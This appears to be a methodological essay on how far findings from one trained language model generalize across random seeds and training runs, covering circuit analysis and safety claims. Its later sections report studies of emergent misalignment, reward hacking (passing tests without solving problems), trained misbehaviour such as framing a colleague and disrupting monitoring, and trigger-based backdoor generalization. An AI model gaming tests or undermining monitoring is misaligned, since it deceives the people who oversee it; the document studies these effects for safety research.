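| Developmental | When they form | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | Where they are | The head is in layer 3 of both, or halfway through both |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | A later head uses this head's output in both |
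| Configurational | Their geometry | The head's weights lie in the same region of weight space in both |

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement, so two circuits that do different jobs aren't the same circuit, even if their positions are similar. The other senses add detail, and a finding may generalize in one of them but not in another.

Trott considers induction heads the most promising candidates for generalization because they correspond across models in several senses at once. For example, they rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested this relation in three models from different families, each with about a billion active parameters. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy at continuing a repeated pattern to between 0% and 0.3% in all three. The models scored only 1% to 5% before the removal, but guessing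 would have scored almost nothing because the patterns consisted of random tokens.

### Consistent timing, varying position

Trott tested the developmental and positional senses on previous-token heads, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on sentences from ten stories and measured every head's average share of attention from each token to the one before it. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

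These heads typically appeared between steps 512 and 2,000. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the top scores across all sizes and seeds. Some of this fit is expected, because any scores that start low, end high and rise at about the same time will fit one curve well. Only four of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000, so the test could also have missed moderate differences in timing, but it would have clearly shown a head that formed ten times later in some runs. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply.

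The heads' position in the network varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured where the heads attended, but not whether the models' predictions depended on them.

Rivière and Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern for a more specific function. The word "lamb" means an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". In the main release of Pythia-14M, head 3.2 directed an average of 76% of its attention from such nouns to the adjective that settled their meaning. In the nine other seeds, the strongest head of this kind was in layer 3 in about half the models and in layer 4 in the rest. These heads developed at nearly the same point in training in all of them, mostly between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

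Someone who had studied only the main release of Pythia-14M might have reported that the model resolves ambiguous words in layer 3. They might also have misjudged what head 3.2 does, but they could have discovered that mistake without more seeds. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.2 mostly attended to "of". Head 3.1 still attended to the adjective, but neither head did much when a verb supplied the clue.

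Disabling these two heads made the model's representations of ambiguous words match human judgements less closely, and disabling two other heads in the same layer reduced the match less. Rivière and Trott ran this causal test only on the main release, so for the other seeds we know where heads attend but not how much they affect this match.

The location of important heads can differ between runs by more than one layer. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds on stories mixed with a recall task, in which the model had to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, removing four heads in the last two layers cut it from 53% to 27%. Those late heads hardly mattered in the first run, but removing the same four first-layer heads in the second run cut its accuracy to 25%.

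The second run also scored 66% on examples made harder by longer gaps and distracting text, against 33% for the first, and Xu connects this with the second run's more widely spread circuit. Two runs are too few to establish such a link. The first run had also scored 94% on the harder examples earlier in training, when the same four heads already accounted for most of its performance on the task.

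Position is much more stable among models that inherit their weights. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) trained three models from the body of one donor network, changing the initial word embeddings, the data order and the tokenizer. It compared the models' sets of induction heads using the *Jaccard index*, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. When the donor already had induction heads, the index was between 0.83 and 0.87. When it had none, the heads formed anew in each model, in 19 different places out of 144. A claim about position may therefore hold for every model fine-tuned from one pretrained model but fail for another pretraining run.

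An attention head's approximate position seems to generalize across runs better than its exact position. Bali and colleagues found that most heads' closest match in another run was at a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers. Heads were also considerably more stable across runs when the researchers used AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at each step independently of the gradient.

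### One model can have several explanations

Even a claim about one instance may not be the only one that fits. The small XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained shows how large the problem can be. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they then listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or".
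- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching units in the network always had the same effect on the output.

The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm search found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. The researchers repeated the experiment with other small networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but no network had exactly one circuit explanation.

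These counts probably overstate the disagreement that matters in practice, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Méloux and colleagues also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But a researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm does need one, and passing the usual tests doesn't show that an explanation is unique.

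*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in language models. The researchers used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections that the search had selected only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The difference in connections therefore does not necessarily mean that the models handle rare and common tokens differently. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

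The search had apparently been choosing among redundant connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. So two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation, and a researcher comparing circuits from two runs should first compare circuits from repeated searches of one run. If those differ just as much, the comparison between runs gives no evidence that the runs differ.

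Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits inflated their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search had rejected.

### Randomness in the analysis

The examples a researcher uses to find a circuit are a sample, and a different sample can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. They resampled the examples for three standard tasks 100 times each and searched for a circuit each time. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which is about what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared 72 of them. Changing the search settings could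 alter the circuit even more, and in one case left an overlap of only 0.09 with a typical circuit.

The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. They also note that a circuit may be unstable because the model has several equally good circuits, in which case more data won't narrow them to one. The instability may also come from a noisy search, which more data or a better method will help.

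Both causes seem to be at work. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a search method that was at least as consistent across data samples as the standard one, and often more so. But when GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, its circuits still fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with almost no overlap. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different patterns. Makou and colleagues' results suggest checking whether each circuit also works on the other group's sentences. Whatever that check shows, a claim based on one sentence pattern should name that pattern.

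Control experiments can be unstable as well. To show that a circuit matters, researchers often compare the effect of removing its heads with the effect of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Xu did this for 11 induction heads in Pythia 1B. The intact model continued 4.05% of the random patterns correctly. Removing the 11 heads reduced this to 0%, but removing random heads in the original control raised it to 36.05%. Eight more random sets gave an average of 8.02%, with a range of 0.65% to 28.3%, and Xu couldn't find a consistent explanation for the large increase.

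The circuit would have looked extraordinarily specific if compared only with the first control, and hardly more important than random heads if compared only with the lowest one. Using more controls also strengthens the evidence by an amount we can calculate. If the chosen heads were no more important than the others, removing them would do more damage than removing any of k random sets with probability 1/(k + 1). That probability is 50% with one control, 10% with Xu's nine, and 5%, the usual threshold, with 19. Testing random sets takes far less compute than another training run, so there is little excuse for using only one control.

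### The case for generalizing from one model

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) presents the most encouraging evidence for single-model work. The researchers followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The task they studied in most detail was completing a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. For example, the correct completion of "John and Mary were thirsty, so John bought a coffee for" is "Mary".

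In Pythia-160M, the circuit has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. A second group uses this to steer attention away from "John". A third group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the probability of "John". For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect on the answer passed through the expected heads. That share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed fairly steady during training once the circuit had formed, and was also high in the larger models.

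The roles of individual heads were less permanent. Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance didn't suffer. A report that head 4.6 copies names could therefore have become false later in the same run, while the description of the three steps would have remained accurate.

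In the experiments on seeds, too, function and timing were fairly consistent but exact position wasn't. Similarly, the arithmetic networks followed the same general principles with different components. Tigges and colleagues' results therefore support generalizing the outline of a circuit much more than the specific heads in it.

These results don't show how often another run would have the same circuit, though. Tigges and colleagues used one run at each size, and successive checkpoints of a run are not independent samples. The different sizes do start from different initial weights, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effect of chance, but from only a handful of models. With a share of 50% or 70%, the models may also reach the answer in other ways. The circuit's outline already differed in one respect, since Pythia-160M lacked a type of head that the larger models used to detect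 repeated names.

The tasks were easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. All the models also came from one family. A finding from one model is therefore most likely to generalize when it describes a simple function useful to nearly any language model, and least likely when it is about particular attention heads.

### A worked example

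Suppose a paper claims that "head 5.1 in model M finds the subject of the sentence". In this invented example, M chooses the right verb form, such as "the keys on the table *are*", 95% of the time, but only 60% of the time without head 5.1. Removing any one of 19 randomly chosen heads from nearby layers instead leaves accuracy at 90% or higher. The result holds on new examples of four sentence patterns, but the head attends to the wrong word in questions.

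Even for M alone, the claim must be narrower. The removal test shows that M relies on the head, but not that the head finds the subject by itself, and the failure on questions limits where the description applies. The researcher should then train more runs and use the same rule to look for such a head in each, picking the head on one set of sentences and measuring its importance on another, as when choosing the best of several runs.

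| Runs, including M | Invented result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head 5.1 passes the tests | M relies heavily on head 5.1 to choose verb forms in four sentence patterns. The recipe can produce such a head. |
| 3 | Each run has one such head: 5.1, 5.7 and 6.3 | At least 37% of runs of this recipe rely heavily on a single head for this task. Its exact position varies. |
| 10 | Nine runs have one such head, in layer 5 or 6. The tenth spreads the job over three heads. | At least 61% of runs rely heavily on a single head in layer 5 or 6. The recipe can also produce a different arrangement. |

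The percentages are 95% lower limits that count M like any other run. If the researcher became interested in this kind of head because M had one, only the other runs are a fair sample. The limits then fall to 22% for three runs and 57% for ten. The claim about layers 5 and 6 also assumes that the researcher chose that range before looking at the ten runs.

Only the first claim should use the name "head 5.1", because head 5.1 in another run has no special connection to head 5.1 in M. Even ten runs of the same training recipe support a claim only about that recipe, not about transformers in general.

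## Judging a safety claim made from one model

A developer can support the claim "this model behaves safely" without training another model. The claim "this training method produces safe models" is about the method, so supporting it takes more training runs.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 3,000 unsafe requests, drawn at random from the kind it expects from users, and the chatbot refuses them all. The company can then be 95% confident that this chatbot fails on fewer than 0.1% of such requests. Other training runs don't affect that conclusion, because people will use only this chatbot. But the test covers only one run of the training recipe. Perhaps only one run in ten would do as well, and testing the same chatbot on another 3,000 requests wouldn't rule that out.

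### From safe models to a safe method

Developers reuse much of one model's training for the next, so they have a practical reason to make claims about training recipes. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview partly from evidence about earlier models. Anthropic had seen no warning signs that those models were consistently pursuing harmful goals, and it believes they couldn't have hidden such goals reliably. It infers that its development pipeline "tends to produce" models without such goals. It applies this conclusion to Mythos Preview, but gives it less weight than before because the new model was unusually far ahead of its predecessor.

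A record of safe past models is better evidence than a single safe model, and Anthropic combines it with direct tests and monitoring of Mythos Preview. But successive models are not repeated runs of the same training process. Even if they were, ten safe models in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that at least 74% of runs turn out safe. The argument therefore depends more on how similar the past models' training was to the new model's than on how many past models there were.

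Anthropic also tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. This is useful evidence about similar training procedures, but Anthropic tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4, and it says the large difference in capability limits its confidence that the finding applies to Mythos Preview.

How a developer uses its safety tests can weaken even a claim about the one model tested. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* objects to running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide its training. If training continues until a snapshot passes, the released model is bound to pass, so passing is weaker evidence that it is safe.

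Suppose every snapshot misbehaves in 2% of situations and the test covers 100 situations. A single snapshot has a 13% chance of passing without a failure. With ten snapshots and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 76%. Real snapshots resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. The developer should still test the chosen model on situations that were not used to train or choose it.

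### When an old evaluation no longer applies

A safety evaluation applies to the weights that the developer tested. Further training changes those weights and can make the model less safe, even if the new data have nothing to do with safety. The small Llama and Mistral models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on general questions and answers unrelated to safety, so their original scores would have misled anyone who relied on them.

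The size of the change depended on the data. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that new content matters more than the process of fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, became less harmful, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards. A developer therefore needs to test the new model, because subtracting a standard amount from the old score won't correct it.

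A model retrained from scratch with the same recipe also needs new tests, even if the seed is the same, because it can still differ from the original.

A claim about one instance may need repeated testing too. The same fine-tuned model got noticeably different scores on repeated runs of the same test, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The Llama models were also somewhat more harmful on average at higher randomness settings. Users can often change that setting, so a test at one setting may not cover how people will use the model.

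### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the original 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some about taking over the world. It misbehaved in 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

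In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds for all but one model. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model rated the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The table gives the secure copy's average rating minus the insecure copy's, with p-values in brackets. A positive number means the insecure copy was more misaligned.

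| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 (<0.001) | 4.42 (<0.001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 (<0.001) | 1.21 (<0.001) | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (0.205) | 2.29 (0.010) | One seed |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 (0.051) | 2.06 (<0.001) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (0.192) | 1.00 (<0.001) | One seed |
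| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 (0.732) | 0.35 (0.299) | Neither |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) | Neither |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 (0.289) | 0.24 (0.376) | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 (0.151) | −0.48 (0.653) | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 (0.287) | 0.18 (0.387) | Neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 (0.274) | 0.28 (0.265) | Neither |
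| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 (0.853) | – | None on its one seed |

The figures don't show that the seed decided whether the three "one seed" models became misaligned. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89 points. The two results differ by 0.95 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.06² + 0.89²), or about 1.4, so both seeds could easily have had the same true effect. For Llama-3.1-70B, the p-value on seed 100 missed the usual 5% threshold by only 0.001.

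Two seeds are also too few to estimate precisely how often any one model would show the effect. If both are positive, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 22% of such fine-tuning runs would show it, and if both are negative, only that at most 78% would. Six models showed no effect on either seed. If they all have the same rate, their 12 negative results together put it below about 22%, at the same confidence level. So the table is decent evidence that insecure code rarely has this effect on models like these six, but poor evidence that GPT-OSS-120B in particular is immune.

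All these seeds are fine-tuning seeds, so nothing here shows whether a new pretraining run of DeepSeek-V3.1 would be equally susceptible.

The fine-tuning data made a much clearer difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on the same test. Bad medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm and safety, which probably explains much of the difference. Any statement about the rarity of emergent misalignment therefore has to specify the fine-tuning data.

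Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning early. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. But the safe stopping point could differ between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with seed 100 and step 12 with seed 200. Reusing step 24 for seed 200 would have produced a misaligned model.

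### Problems that more seeds would not reveal

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is for a different reason. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

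Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment and don't dispute that it is real. They tested only one base model and report no comparison between seeds, so their results don't show what share of runs would be affected. The results do show why repeating a run isn't enough, since fifty seeds trained on the same mismatched answers could all have shown the same false cure.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that measured misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They tested eight open models with 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Two runs with the same misalignment score may therefore need different safeguards.

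Some evidence also suggests that chance has little influence on this kind of fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that learned the advice equally well and stayed meaningfully better aligned. With these data, misalignment seems to follow fairly predictably from how well the model learns the task. However, they varied the schedule deliberately, and comparing many seeds might still reveal exceptions.

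### Deliberately misaligned test models

Safety researchers also train models to misbehave to study the causes and test detection methods. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trying to reproduce an Anthropic result. Anthropic had found that models that learned *reward hacking* also became misaligned in other ways. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

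In one setup, Golechha and colleagues trained four open models on documents about such hacks, then on coding problems with flawed tests, using two seeds for each model. The two Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to hack with either. The next table gives the percentage of the Olmo models' answers that were misaligned.

| Model | Seed | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
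|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B | 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B | 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B | 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

The averages for Olmo 7B are less than three points apart, but the scores for framing a colleague differ by 26 points. If each of those scores comes from 100 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The 10-point difference for Olmo 32B could well be noise. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking was consistent across their runs but the resulting misalignment varied. A detection method that works on one of these models should therefore be shown to work on others trained with the same recipe before anyone relies on it.

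The same training can produce a behaviour with one random seed and not with another. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to act like a US president whenever it saw a code containing that president's number. They then tested codes for presidents left out of the training data. Models trained with some seeds generalized to these codes, and others did not. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss. Someone who trained one model and watched only its training loss could have missed that the recipe can produce this behaviour.

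### Reward models with equal accuracy

An older experiment shows how differences between seeds can spread from one model to another. Developers often train or guide a language model with a *reward model*, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% at predicting which summary people preferred, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

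The reward models differed more when they had to choose answers. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen answers much lower scores than reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that chose them.

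Two reward models that share a pretraining run tend to share errors, so one is a poor check on the other. Suppose that 16 answers are equally good, and that a reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The answer it scores highest will be overrated by about 1.77 points on average. A second reward model with unrelated errors would score that answer correctly on average, but if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would overrate it by about 0.88 points.

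Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models to select among a language model's summaries. A larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one produced without selection 85.3% of the time when single reward models made the selection, 87.3% when groups of five with different fine-tuning seeds did, and 90% when groups of five with different pretraining seeds did.

Averaging didn't help with errors that all the reward models shared. When the researchers trained an assistant to get high scores, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, even when the scores were averaged across reward models from five pretraining seeds. In the human preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

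### The cost of repeating large runs

A safety claim about a deployed model doesn't require repeating its pretraining, and the money would be better spent on testing that model. A claim about the training method needs evidence of how much models vary between runs, even if that evidence is missing because pretraining a frontier model costs too much to repeat. A developer that can afford only one run can still say that its method produced one model that passed certain tests.

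Later stages of training can be cheap to repeat. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini paid $17.42 per run for one dataset and $37.95 for the other, but they compared several runs only on the cheaper dataset. At the lower price, 29 runs would cost about $505, excluding tests, and would give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in a tenth of runs. The researchers suggest reviewers consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

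Confirming a small effect can take many training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 seeds for each version of its recipe. One of its three runs scored low, and the paper takes this as a sign that roughly one run in three fails. With only three runs, however, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 1% to 91%.

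Repeating only the later training stages is most useful to a developer that plans to keep fine-tuning the same pretrained model, because it shows how much results will vary from one update to the next. But it can make the whole training recipe look more consistent than it is. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that failures to refuse correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data.

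Another option is to repeat the whole training recipe with much smaller models. This includes the variation from pretraining, but it works only if small models can show the behaviour. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, the only models affected on both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters, and none with 8 billion or fewer showed a significant effect. A developer that checked for emergent misalignment only in small reruns could easily have found nothing, however many it trained.
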